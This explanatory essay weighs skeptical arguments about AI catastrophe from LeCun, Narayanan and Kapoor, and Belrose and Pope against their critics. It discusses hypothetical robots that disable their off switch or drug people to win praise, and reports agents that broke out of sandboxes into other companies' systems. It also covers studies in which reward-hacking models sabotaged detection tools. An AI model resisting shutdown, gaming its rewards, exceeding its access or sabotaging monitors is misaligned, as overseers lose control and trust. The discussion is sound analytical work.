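LeCun's method for building a world model, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), compresses what the system sees into an abstract summary and predicts the next summary rather than every pixel. A model watching a street should predict that a car will turn, but it can ignore the leaves on the trees. A robot using one version, Meta's V-JEPA 2, followed commands to move objects it had never seen before, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. The technology is still young, and the head of another start-up in the field told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are roughly equivalent to GPT-2.

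Planning happens at several levels. LeCun's example is a trip from his office at New York University to Paris. At the top level, the plan is to get to the airport and catch a plane. The objective at the level below is then to reduce the distance to the airport, so the planner decides to go down to the street and take a taxi.

The planner has to satisfy two kinds of objective. The task objective measures how far the predicted outcome is from the goal. Guardrail objectives are permanent terms that add a cost for anything unsafe along the way:

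total cost = task cost of the final state + guardrail costs of all the states on the way

Suppose a robot has to carry a kettle of boiling water across a kitchen, and it picks the path with the fewest penalty points. The direct path takes 20 seconds and passes right beside a toddler, and the path around the table takes 35. Each second adds one point, and a guardrail adds 1,000 points for bringing boiling water within a meter of a child. The direct path gets 1,020 points and the other gets 35, so the robot goes around the table, even if someone has told it to hurry.

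LeCun describes objective-driven systems as safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Fine-tuning makes an LLM less likely to produce something dangerous, but an unusual prompt may still get it to do so. An objective-driven system would predict the consequences of a plan and check them against its guardrails before acting. LeCun told TIME that such a system could not, by construction, produce an output that violated its guardrails.

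That guarantee is only as reliable as the world model's predictions. If the toddler is behind a chair and the predictions don't include them, the robot calculates a cost of 20 points for the direct path and takes it, because it predicts no guardrail violation. In the Harvard lecture, LeCun listed planning with inaccurate world models among the problems still to solve, along with how a system should learn its cost module.

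### The coffee robot

LeCun's first argument against catastrophe is that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. He points out that orangutans are smart but have no desire to dominate anyone, because they aren't a social species. He also says the most intelligent people are mostly not the ones who want to lead. He thinks people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human nature onto machines.

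LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made this argument in Scientific American in 2019. It set off a long exchange on Facebook, preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals have reasons to seek the same means, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. Stuart Russell illustrated it with a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human.

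Say the coffee is worth 1 point and the chance that the human intervenes is 5 percent. The robot's expected score is 0.95 if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. It will therefore press the button, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct or a desire for power. The same is true for any chance of intervention above zero.

LeCun replied that this could happen only if people smart enough to build a superintelligent machine were stupid enough to give it an objective with no safeguards. He said a car without brakes would kill people too, and asked why anyone would leave out the brakes. He is right in the coffee example. With a 10-point penalty for pressing the button, the robot would score −9 by pressing it, so it does not press it.

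Richard Mallah, another participant, objected that there are too many such caveats to write each one into the objective. If the penalty covers the button but not the kitchen door, the robot can lock the human out. Zador had suggested something similar in the robot's defense, saying that an all-powerful robot wouldn't need to kill anyone because it could put a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off should also be avoided.

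LeCun also argued that the robot has no further reason to preserve itself once the coffee arrives, and that its makers can add new terms to the objective if it misbehaves. He said that even a superintelligent machine is vulnerable to physical attack, much as a virus can kill a person. He also said that a second machine, designed only to neutralize the first, would win if it had similar computing power, because specialized machines beat general ones. His first argument doesn't cover open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible on the stock market. The second machine would also need the right objectives, because the wrong ones would leave people facing a machine built to fight.

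LeCun also offered Facebook as an example of how people correct bad objectives. He said the company had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell replied that this proved his point, since Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reaches billions of people. The example supports both of them, because Facebook made the mistake and then fixed it, but the algorithm it was fixing had no ability to resist the change.

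Yoshua Bengio, who moderated, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent probability of solving the problem, while Russell was unwilling to accept the remaining risk. Bengio thought people would probably handle it but couldn't be sure. He later became one of the most alarmed people in the field, particularly about AI self-preservation and deception, although in January 2026 he told Goldman (2026) that new research had made him much more optimistic.

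The alignment researcher Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, thinks the whole exchange was confused. He says they should have debated how likely it is, given the objectives an AI system might plausibly have, that seeking power is the best strategy or that the system learns to seek it. Russell had shown that seeking power is the best strategy in one small model, and LeCun had shown how to fix that model. Neither result is much evidence of how often real systems will have the problem.

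### Byrnes on the missing objectives

LeCun's second premise is that people will build in the objectives. His 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes how. The machine's basic drives are determined by the intrinsic cost, which is the fixed part of its cost module. Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, collected everything specific that the paper says about the intrinsic cost. LeCun suggests that a robot might feel something like hunger when its battery is low, pain when something threatens to damage it, and curiosity in new situations. It might also enjoy human company and praise, and dislike seeing people in pain.

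Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on how to give brain-like AI good motives, shares many of LeCun's assumptions about how such AI will work. But he argues that several of these drives would turn a machine against its makers. A robot that wants a full battery, and suspects people might not recharge it, has a reason to make sure it can recharge without permission. Designers could leave out hunger and pain, but the machine may need curiosity to learn at all. Even a useful motive, such as wanting to design a better solar cell, gives a machine a reason to gather resources and avoid interference.

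LeCun's social drives are supposed to counteract this, but the paper describes them in only a few sentence fragments, so Byrnes had to guess how an engineer might implement them. People could watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with humans, whether it is in their company, whether they are happy, whether someone is praising it, and whether anyone is in pain. A neural network would learn to predict the ratings, with pain counting against the total. Engineers would then freeze the network and put it in the cost module.

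Suppose the robot straps people into beds and keeps them on a heroin drip, so that they thank it deliriously all day. The first four ratings are 10 and the last is 0, which is a perfect score. A pleasant family dinner would score lower, because people at dinner rarely praise the robot the whole time.

Byrnes doesn't claim that a robot would necessarily do this, but he worries that a capable planner searches through a huge number of possible actions, including ones unlike anything in its training. If the frozen network gives a mistakenly high score to some strange situation, the search will tend to find it. When LeCun proposed in 2019 that one AI could set another's objectives, Bengio raised a related problem. He said that optimizing a system against a fixed judge doesn't work, because the system settles on a single type of output that the judge scores highly.

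LeCun's insistence on fixed objectives is also hard to reconcile with one of his main defenses in 2019, that people could quickly change an objective that turned out to be wrong. In the 2022 paper, he says that neither learning nor outside modification should be able to change the intrinsic cost module, so that the machine can't drift into bad behavior. Perhaps he means that only the manufacturer could replace the module, between versions. But people would then still need to be able to replace it in a machine that would rather keep its present objectives, which brings back Russell's problem.

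He also wants AI platforms to be open source, meaning that anyone can download and modify them. Anyone who can modify the code can presumably delete a guardrail. In the Harvard slides, LeCun said that if bad people had powerful AI, the "Good Guys' AI police" would take it down.

LeCun doesn't think choosing the guardrails is especially hard, because it resembles writing laws, which societies have done for thousands of years. He thinks it will be easier with machines, since engineers can edit a machine's objectives directly, while societies can only influence a person's through education and punishment. But laws work partly because most people already care about others, and because the police can usually overpower those who don't. LeCun himself told Russell that attempts to keep corporations and governments in line occasionally fail, and called this a more immediate existential threat than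 AI.

Byrnes thinks LeCun's design could lead to controllable AI if somebody solved this problem. One response, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, suggests changes to the design that might help. Byrnes doesn't accept that motivation is a detail a vision paper can leave out. He writes that if biologists proposed to engineer a new intelligent species and devoted a few vague sentences to whether it would care about people, everyone would want them to stop until they had an answer.

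### Turbojets and new paradigms

LeCun's other two premises are that progress will be gradual and that engineers will make AI safe along the way. He expects AI to be as smart as a cat, and then a dog, before it matches a person. "If you realize it's not safe," he said, "you just don't build it." He told TIME that people like Eliezer Yudkowsky imagine somebody switching on a superintelligence that immediately escapes, which he compared to building the first transatlantic jet and putting a thousand people in it without a test flight. He had said earlier in Paris that nobody could have explained in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, because turbojets did not exist yet, and that the same is true of human-level AI.

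TIME's editors added a note to the interview saying that thousands of passengers died in the process of making airliners safe. LeCun accepts that there will be mistakes with AI too. But after a plane crash, investigators can study the wreckage and engineers can change the next plane. The comparison works for AI only if the early failures are small enough to learn from, so his premise about safety depends on his premise that progress will be gradual.

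In May 2026 Scott Alexander questioned how much time there will be. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* responds to people who say that human-level AI requires a new paradigm and is therefore too far away to worry about. Alexander grants for the sake of argument that LLMs won't get there. He then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has already lasted. A simple formula gives the results he reports. If *a* is the number of years since the last breakthrough, the chance of another one within *t* years is:

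t / (a + t)

LLMs and the transformer, the network design behind them, date from 2017, nine years ago. The chance of an equally important advance within three years is therefore 3/12, or 25 percent. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25 percent in a little over five years.

The formula gives a 53 percent chance of an advance as important as the LLM within ten years. It is a rule of thumb and can't support a precise forecast, but LeCun similarly thinks his world models may take about a decade. The disagreement is mostly about whether a decade is a long time.

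Alexander doesn't argue that the new machines would be hard to control, and LeCun could accept all his numbers without becoming more worried. But the essay may weaken the comparison with turbojets, because engineers might not get decades of cautious testing between the first prototype and a very powerful system. Alexander says that companies spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up. They now have enormous data centers, so they could train a new design at full scale almost immediately.

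A new paradigm could also be less safe than the old one. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist who now runs a research organization, told the publication Transformer that an LLM picks up something close to ordinary human values from its training text. Systems that learn only by trial and error don't start with those values. In an early OpenAI experiment, agents that were supposed to race boats drove in circles to collect points. LeCun wants planning to replace most trial and error, but his planner would also pursue whatever its cost module rewarded.

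### Cats and a failed prediction

LeCun sounds like a capability denier partly because of his comparisons. In the Harvard lecture, he said that any house cat can plan complex actions, any ten-year-old can learn to clear the dinner table in one go, and any 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours. Robots come nowhere close. These comparisons concern physical skill and speed of learning, where the gap is real. Waymo's driving software has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads, as Transformer notes. The comparisons don't imply that cats are better than LLMs at mathematics, and LeCun has never said they are. He cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find easy are often hard for machines, and vice versa.

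He also often disparages AI. In the lecture at Brown University in April 2026, he said "AI sucks" and added that language systems "fool us into thinking they are smart". Someone who heard only that might mistake his views for Emily Bender's. At Harvard two years earlier, one of his slides read "Machine Learning sucks! (compared to humans and animals)", and another called the performance of LLMs "amazing" before listing their mistakes. The LessWrong commenter who traced capability denial to LeCun could have found plenty of quotations to support the claim, but only by cutting out the qualifications.

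His predictions about LLMs better justify the reputation. TIME reported in 2023 that he believed they were a fad that would "soon hit a dead end". In July 2026, the publication Transformer found little hard evidence that scaling would stop working any time soon.

In the Harvard slides, he also gave a mathematical reason why LLMs were "doomed". If each token an LLM writes has a probability *e* of taking the answer somewhere it can't recover from, the probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is:

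P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37 percent of the time, and an answer of 1,000 tokens about 0.004 percent of the time. LeCun concluded that nobody could fix this without a major redesign, and he listed reasoning, planning, mathematics and tool use among things LLMs were not good at.

That was in March 2024. By September 2026 OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which takes far more than 1,000 tokens of reasoning. The formula assumes that every error is final, but a model that checks its work can notice a mistake and go back. LeCun might say that reinforcement learning and automatic proof checkers amount to a redesign, but the models still write one token at a time, which is what he argued would doom them.

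He was slow to adjust, and in May 2026 he was still saying that AI tools are "still not very good at reasoning", according to the trade publication Capacity, which quotes his interview in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). He also told Axios that forecasts of AI eliminating 20 percent of jobs were "ridiculously stupid", because new technologies have historically taken about 15 years to deliver their promised productivity gains. This objection is about how quickly the economy changes, so it would apply even if the models reasoned perfectly.

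### His position in October 2026

LeCun credited AI with more ability when he spoke in Seoul on October 12. According to the Chinese financial site JRJ, he said that AI can already prove mathematical theorems and pass professional exams, while robots still struggle with household chores that many ten-year-olds can do without training. He had earlier counted mathematics among AI's weaknesses. He still thought LLMs lack a reliable understanding of cause and effect in the physical world.

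LeCun had given Forlini the interview at the start of that month, after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into computer systems. He had "zero concerns" about the incidents and blamed the people in charge. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that many AI companies don't understand cybersecurity. He dismissed much of the worry about AI safety as the "paranoia" of effective altruists, members of a philosophical movement that has long been concerned about existential risk. Forlini notes that an OpenAI safety researcher had also complained that week about companies' grasp of security, but gave it as a main reason AI might do "great harm to the world".

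LeCun's explanation is plausible, but it is uncomfortably close to Russell's example of the coffee robot, which does exactly what its makers asked. In 2019 LeCun asked why anyone would be stupid enough to leave out safeguards. His answer in 2026 seems to be that some of the richest AI companies in the world did so because they were bad at security. His own plan for solving alignment, in the Harvard slides, was "trial and error and testing in sand-boxed systems", yet he says these companies designed their sandboxes badly. Better engineering might well have prevented the incidents, but his case also requires companies to do that engineering every time it matters.

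### If today's systems are not too weak

LeCun often makes two separate arguments in the same interview. The first is that today's systems are too weak to take over. In 2023 he told TIME that there was "certainly no existential risk" from them. The Decoder reported that in 2025 he called Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, "deluded about the dangers and power of current AI systems". In Seoul, according to 박, he said that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity. The second is that future systems, however capable, will be controllable because engineers will design them that way.

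The second argument doesn't cover LLMs. LeCun wrote in 2024 that they "are not controllable", and he said in Seoul that fine-tuning alone can hardly constrain their behavior completely. He also said there that developers can tune LLMs to avoid dangerous answers, but that is much less than he promises for objective-driven AI. So if LLM-based systems become powerful enough to be dangerous before his alternative is ready, its safety by design won't help.

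LeCun hasn't published probabilities, but invented ones show how much depends on this. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that LLM-based systems would permanently escape control if they became powerful enough to take over, and a 0.1 percent chance for objective-driven systems. If *q* is the probability that LLM-based systems become that powerful first, the total risk is:

q × 20% + (1 − q) × 0.1%

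At *q* = 1 percent, the risk is about 0.3 percent. At *q* = 30 percent, it is about 6 percent, and making objective-driven AI perfectly safe would barely reduce it. On these numbers, LeCun's confidence depends mainly on a forecast about what LLMs can't do, and he has already got one such forecast wrong. Writers worried about AI risk are therefore right to challenge him about capabilities, but they would be wrong to say he denies that AI is advancing, because he could acknowledge every advance so far and still put *q* at 1 percent.

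The failures of robots are weak evidence for a low *q*. A system that can't clear a table might still be extremely good at hacking or persuasion, which would matter more in a takeover. LeCun would have to show that planning a takeover also requires an understanding of the physical world that LLMs can't acquire. He believes this, but the theorem-proving results should make him less sure of where LLMs' limits are.

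Some of LeCun's case doesn't depend on AI being weak. An LLM has no evolved urge to dominate, it runs in a data center that people can switch off, and defenders will have AI too. In Seoul he said that AI may eventually favor defenders against cyberattacks, because they usually have more resources than attackers and can share what they learn more openly. He also admitted that it isn't simple to build systems that check safety constraints before acting, though he considers it an engineering problem. Until someone builds them, controlling LLM-based agents depends largely on ordinary security work at companies that he says are bad at it.

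## Skeptics who accept rapid progress and doubt its consequences

LeCun is confident partly because he expects LLMs to stay too weak to take over. Other skeptics don't rely on that prediction. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to change society slowly even if the models improve quickly. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that training gives developers an unusually direct way to shape an AI system's goals.

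### What "normal" does not mean

Narayanan and Kapoor write near the top of their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, "To view AI as normal is not to understate its impact". They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. They use the word to mean that people should treat AI as a powerful tool they can keep control of, not as a new species.

Many readers took "normal" to mean minor or predictable. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, written that September, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that their point was not "nothing to see here, move along". Powerful technologies often have social effects that nobody foresaw. They wrote that chatbots that encourage users' delusions had surprised most observers, while the election manipulation many people had predicted had not happened. They thought "AI as Technology" might have been a better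 title in an ideal world, but readers wouldn't have known from it what the two were arguing against.

People who agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor also misread them. Interest in their essay surged after OpenAI released GPT-5 and many users found it disappointing. Narayanan and Kapoor called this strange. They expect slow effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", so neither a weak new model nor a breakthrough the next day would have been evidence for or against their view. Some of their new admirers, like writers who portray skeptics as denying progress, had wrongly assumed that anyone who doubts AI's consequences must doubt its abilities.

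The word "normal" is easy to misread this way. In a Jotwell review, a legal scholar predicted that it would lead to "constructive misinterpretation" but still admired it as a catchphrase. Some opponents of AI also dislike the word, including Watters (2026) in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk to educators.

### Why fast progress could have slow effects

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between methods, applications and adoption. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference use software as the example. An LLM is a method, and a code editor built on it is an application. Adoption starts when individuals use the editor to make simple apps, and it continues as organizations, habits and laws adapt. Methods can advance very fast without speeding up the later stages much.

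Applications are slow to develop when mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through similar practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because the practice had to be safe. Tests can also mislead. A sepsis-prediction tool from the medical software company Epic seemed accurate, then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly been detecting doctors' suspicions.

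Adoption was slow even for electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, the benefits barely showed in productivity statistics. Factories gained little until their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines, reorganized the work and trained people differently. Narayanan and Kapoor see early signs of the same delay with AI. By August 2024, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Those figures are old, and we can't tell from them how long the delay will last.

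### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate argument about safety. They think discussions of superintelligence confuse capability with power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have nearly the same biology as their distant ancestors, yet they can change the planet's climate because they have better tools and knowledge.

A model that could run an electricity grid better than any engineer would still have no power over the grid until a utility connected it to the controls. The utility could limit it to making recommendations, or let it operate a few switches while a simpler program checked for dangerous commands. Security engineers use the term "least privilege" for giving a program only the access its task requires.

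Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely, but they want to stop capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. They say people who fear superintelligence consider this hopeless and concentrate on alignment, which means training AI systems to act in line with people's intentions and values. Narayanan was a guest on *The Ezra Klein Show* in October 2026, and the episode took its title, *Intelligence Isn't Power*, from this distinction between capability and power. The essay *The mistake of conflating intelligence* similarly argues that, regardless of his intelligence, Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider his government legitimate.

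But a system could also gain power that people didn't choose to grant. A sufficiently persuasive one could talk an engineer into connecting it, and one that was good enough at hacking could get access without permission. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting events such as elections. They don't trust existing persuasion tests, because subjects stood to lose at most something like a £20 bonus that they could give to charity.

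Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system acts against its makers' intentions on a huge scale, a "speculative" risk, since further research might show that the true risk is zero. They argue that a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them, but its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with a factory. This is a good answer to the fear of an AI that takes orders too literally, but a weaker one to the fear of an AI that behaves well until it has power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem that AI can help solve.

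### Resilience or nonproliferation

A government worried about dangerous AI can try nonproliferation, which means limiting who can build or obtain powerful systems, for example by requiring licenses or banning companies from publishing a model's weights. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the user is a marketer or a criminal phishing for passwords. Spam filters, secure browsers and staff training work against phishing emails whether a human or an AI wrote them. Nonproliferation, which limits who can build or obtain powerful models, also needs every well-funded laboratory to comply. If it succeeds, many products will depend on a few models and share their flaws, much as worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many computers ran Windows.

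The two authors admit that resilience has a drawback. Making strong AI widely available would help defenders and prevent a few companies from gaining too much control, but it could also release a superintelligence that nobody can contain. They recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course.

The journalist Derek Thompson agreed with Kapoor and Narayanan that the economy still looked normal three and a half years after ChatGPT, with average growth, unemployment under 5 percent and rising employment even for radiologists, but he thought the dangers of AI justified extraordinary regulation. They replied in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They stressed that their argument about misuse had never relied on slow adoption, because a criminal doesn't have to wait for an organization to change its procedures.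 That argument depends instead on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more.

Their best precedent is software that automatically searches other software for flaws. Such programs have been superhuman at this for years and are free to download, yet they are used mainly for defense. These skeptics still don't expect a smooth transition to AI. They say schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk, and describe governments' record on resilience as "underwhelming". This is a serious problem for their case, because defensive tools protect a hospital only if someone pays for them.

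### The reply from AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes AI systems that take over AI research and quickly become superintelligent. The project replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It says the main disagreement is over recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, and it expects that loop to begin within two to ten years. In the reply, the project doesn't accuse Narayanan and Kapoor of thinking AI is fake or has stalled.

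The reply argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, and that hospitals are a bad guide to how those users behave. Two days before work on the reply began, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler". The company took it offline briefly, and people were soon asking it factual questions again. The users who matter most in *AI 2027* are AI companies, governments and armies. If a company can automate its own research, it matters little that a hospital still uses software from 2010.

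The two sides cite very different figures for how much doctors use AI. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 percent used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. The two figures probably measure different things, and neither measures how often a doctor changed a treatment because of a chatbot's answer.

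The reply is more convincing about learning. Some teenagers can drive passably after 10 or 20 hours of practice, so the decades it took to develop self-driving cars may reflect how inefficiently AI learned rather than a limit imposed by the world. But more efficient learning wouldn't remove every delay, because a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years takes that long however clever the person running it is.

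It also asks why human performance should be anywhere near the maximum. In 1980, someone might have chosen professional pundits as the limit of forecasting, but by 2010 a few amateurs had been shown to do much better. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their guide that they had never meant a fixed biological limit. Better tools, including AI, improve human forecasters too. The clarification is fair, but it makes the prediction harder to test because people have to agree on how much AI the human team may use.

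In its reply, the AI Futures Project accepts that controls like monitoring and restricted access will work on roughly human-level AI and could buy time, but expects them to fail against anything much smarter. It borrows a joke about computer security, that a good password protects you from ordinary criminals but not from Mossad. It also points out that intelligence agencies have excellent security and still check whether their employees are loyal.

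*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a later critique, attributes the original essay's popularity mainly to people, "myself included", wanting it to be true. That may well be so, but it doesn't show whether the essay is right.

### The common ground

In July 2025 people from both sides attended a workshop to look for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) then wrote a joint statement with three of *AI 2027*'s authors. Asterisk published it in November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The statement defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply.

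| What both sides accept | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists | Whether it might stop being normal somewhat earlier |
| Strong AGI deployed within a decade would not be normal | Whether a laboratory can build it without slow feedback from the real world |
| AI will probably reach expert scores on most existing benchmarks soon | How much those scores reveal about real work |
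| AI may still fail at chores such as booking a flight in 2029, and strong AGI will probably not have arrived by then | Whether fixing such failures takes five to ten years or much longer |
| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether something far more important will quickly follow |
| Alignment is unsolved | Whether other controls can hold a superhuman system |
| Current AI must not control critical systems | Whether people could hand over more control once they have proof of safety |
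| Companies should accept audits, publish their safety measures and protect whistleblowers | No disagreement stated |
| Governments need more technical expertise | No disagreement stated |
| The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | No disagreement stated |
| A secret, rapid jump in capabilities would be dangerous | Whether self-improvement could produce one, or a lack of real-world data would prevent it |

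The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035, all later than they had estimated in April. They have since estimated that events were moving about 65 percent as fast as their scenario predicted. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

Some of the shared forecasts were too cautious. Both sides wrote that AI would not independently discover new science by early 2029. Less than a year after that statement, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. A defender of the forecast could say that this was mathematics and that people had chosen the problem, but few readers of the statement would have expected it so soon.

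The statement also said that before strong AGI, AI wouldn't be able to work on its own for long periods. By May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan had changed their minds. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, found many problems with Google's evidence, including that the "single prompt" behind the project was thousands of lines long and that the company hadn't released the code. They still counted the project as part of the "mounting evidence" that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

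### Self-improvement and the July hack

Narayanan has also become more explicit about what could overturn the theory. In 2025 he and Kapoor wrote that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles lie outside the technology, but conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if companies achieved it. At a machine learning conference in July 2026, he called the theory correct "unless and until" there is a break in the trend, for example through self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November he and Kapoor helped found a research organization that will study self-improvement, among other things. In the announcement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), who take both AI's potential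 and the bottlenecks seriously, rated views by how seriously they take each.

The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) notes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that each main claim about imminent superintelligence combines a direction with a speed and a scale. Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of the direction but reject the speed.

The Hugging Face hack is harder to reconcile with a central part of Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis, that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be confined to closed environments, but they reached another company anyway. The public noticed, and *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett, 2026) describes neighbors in New Jersey asking their congresswoman about machines taking over the world. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply, perhaps rightly, that better monitoring and access controls might have stopped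 the agents. But a leading AI company had just failed at control without alignment, which they had said was not "particularly hard".

### A doubled score at a law firm

Suppose a new model raises the best score on a hard test of legal drafting from 40 to 80 percent. Mei, an invented lawyer, has cases that take 100 working days. Her firm spends 20 of those days drafting, and the other 80 go to courts, clients and checking. If the new model halves the drafting time, a case takes:

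80 + 20 ÷ 2 = 90 days

The score has doubled, but Mei is only 10 percent faster. Even if drafting were instant, the rest would still take 80 days. The new score would therefore give Narayanan and Kapoor almost no reason to change their view, especially since they had already expected AI to do very well on most benchmarks.

The result would matter more if the test had measured hacking, because an intruder in Mei's network doesn't have to wait for a judge. Narayanan and Kapoor would then need to know whether the firm's defenders also had the new model and were using it.

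Other evidence would count against them more clearly. They agreed in the joint statement that if strong AGI arrives and is deployed within a decade, their view has failed or is no longer useful. AI that beat teams of trained forecasters at predicting elections would refute one of their specific predictions. So would a general-purpose system that did Mei's other 80 days of work without anyone redesigning the firm, if courts and clients accepted it. The AI Futures Project complains, with some justification, that it couldn't get them to give a probability and a date for transformative AI.

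### Belrose and Pope on training

In *AI is easy to control*, published in late 2023, Belrose and Pope estimated the risk of human extinction from AI at 1 percent and called it "a tail risk worth considering" (quoted in Byrnes, 2023, *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*). Their argument is about how training works, so it doesn't require AI to stay weak.

They compared developers with parents and teachers. A parent who wants a child to be honest can explain, praise and punish, but has to leave the learning to the child's brain. A developer can read every weight in a neural network, and training changes those weights directly. Developers also choose everything the network learns from and can test thousands of copies in situations that would be illegal or impossible to arrange for a person.

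Belrose and Pope added that moral judgments are everywhere in human writing, so an LLM should learn them early, before it is capable enough to deceive anyone. They also thought training would tend to remove a secret plot, because the parts of the network that maintained it would contribute nothing to the model's training score, and training could reuse them for something that did.

*AI is easy to control* argued that jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its developer's rules, don't show that AI is hard to control, because a jailbreak is itself a way of controlling an AI. One reply, *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, said that people worried about extinction don't use jailbreaks as an argument.

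Critics of the essay conceded a good deal. Steven Byrnes, who also criticized LeCun's design, was much more pessimistic than Belrose and Pope but welcomed their essay as substantive. Commenting on *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, the researcher Sam Marks agreed that developers have several advantages over anyone trying to influence a human, including access to the model's weights and better control over rewards.

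The main objection, made in *Some quick thoughts*, is that methods for shaping weak systems may not keep smarter ones under control. For example, one network might have the goal of helping people, while another has the goal of getting high ratings and helps people because that earns them. If both give identical answers to every question in training, they get identical scores, so the training doesn't favor the helpful one. The difference appears only when the second network finds a way to get high ratings without helping. Belrose and Pope could answer that pretending takes extra machinery, which training should remove. That is plausible for an elaborate plot, but the goal of getting high ratings may be no more complicated than the goal of helping.

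Access to the weights doesn't settle the matter either. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* points to the "huge gap" between having the weights and understanding what happens inside the network. A developer can adjust billions of weights to improve a score without knowing what motive the changes produced.

### What later experiments found

Experiments since then have supported one part of the argument and weakened another. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. They then asked it selected questions about other subjects, and about 20 percent of its answers were disturbing, for instance that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a security class. An expanded version of the paper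 appeared in *Nature* in January 2026.

Belrose and Pope were right that training can change something like a model's motives, since a few thousand examples changed this model's behavior across many subjects. But the researchers had only trained it to write bad code, and they were surprised by how widely its behavior changed. That is a problem for anyone who expects developers to give models the motives they intend.

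In November 2025, Anthropic found a similar problem using training closer to its own practice. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then rewarded it for passing tests that it could cheat on. Once it learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in other ways. When asked to help build a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversations but not in some longer tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting prevented most of the other misbehavior, but developers had to discover the problem before they could apply this remedy.

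By then even Narayanan and Kapoor had agreed in the Asterisk statement that AI systems would continue to be misaligned, often in ways that tests miss. They could accept this more easily than Belrose and Pope could, because their own case for safety relies on restricting what AI systems can do, whether or not the systems are aligned.

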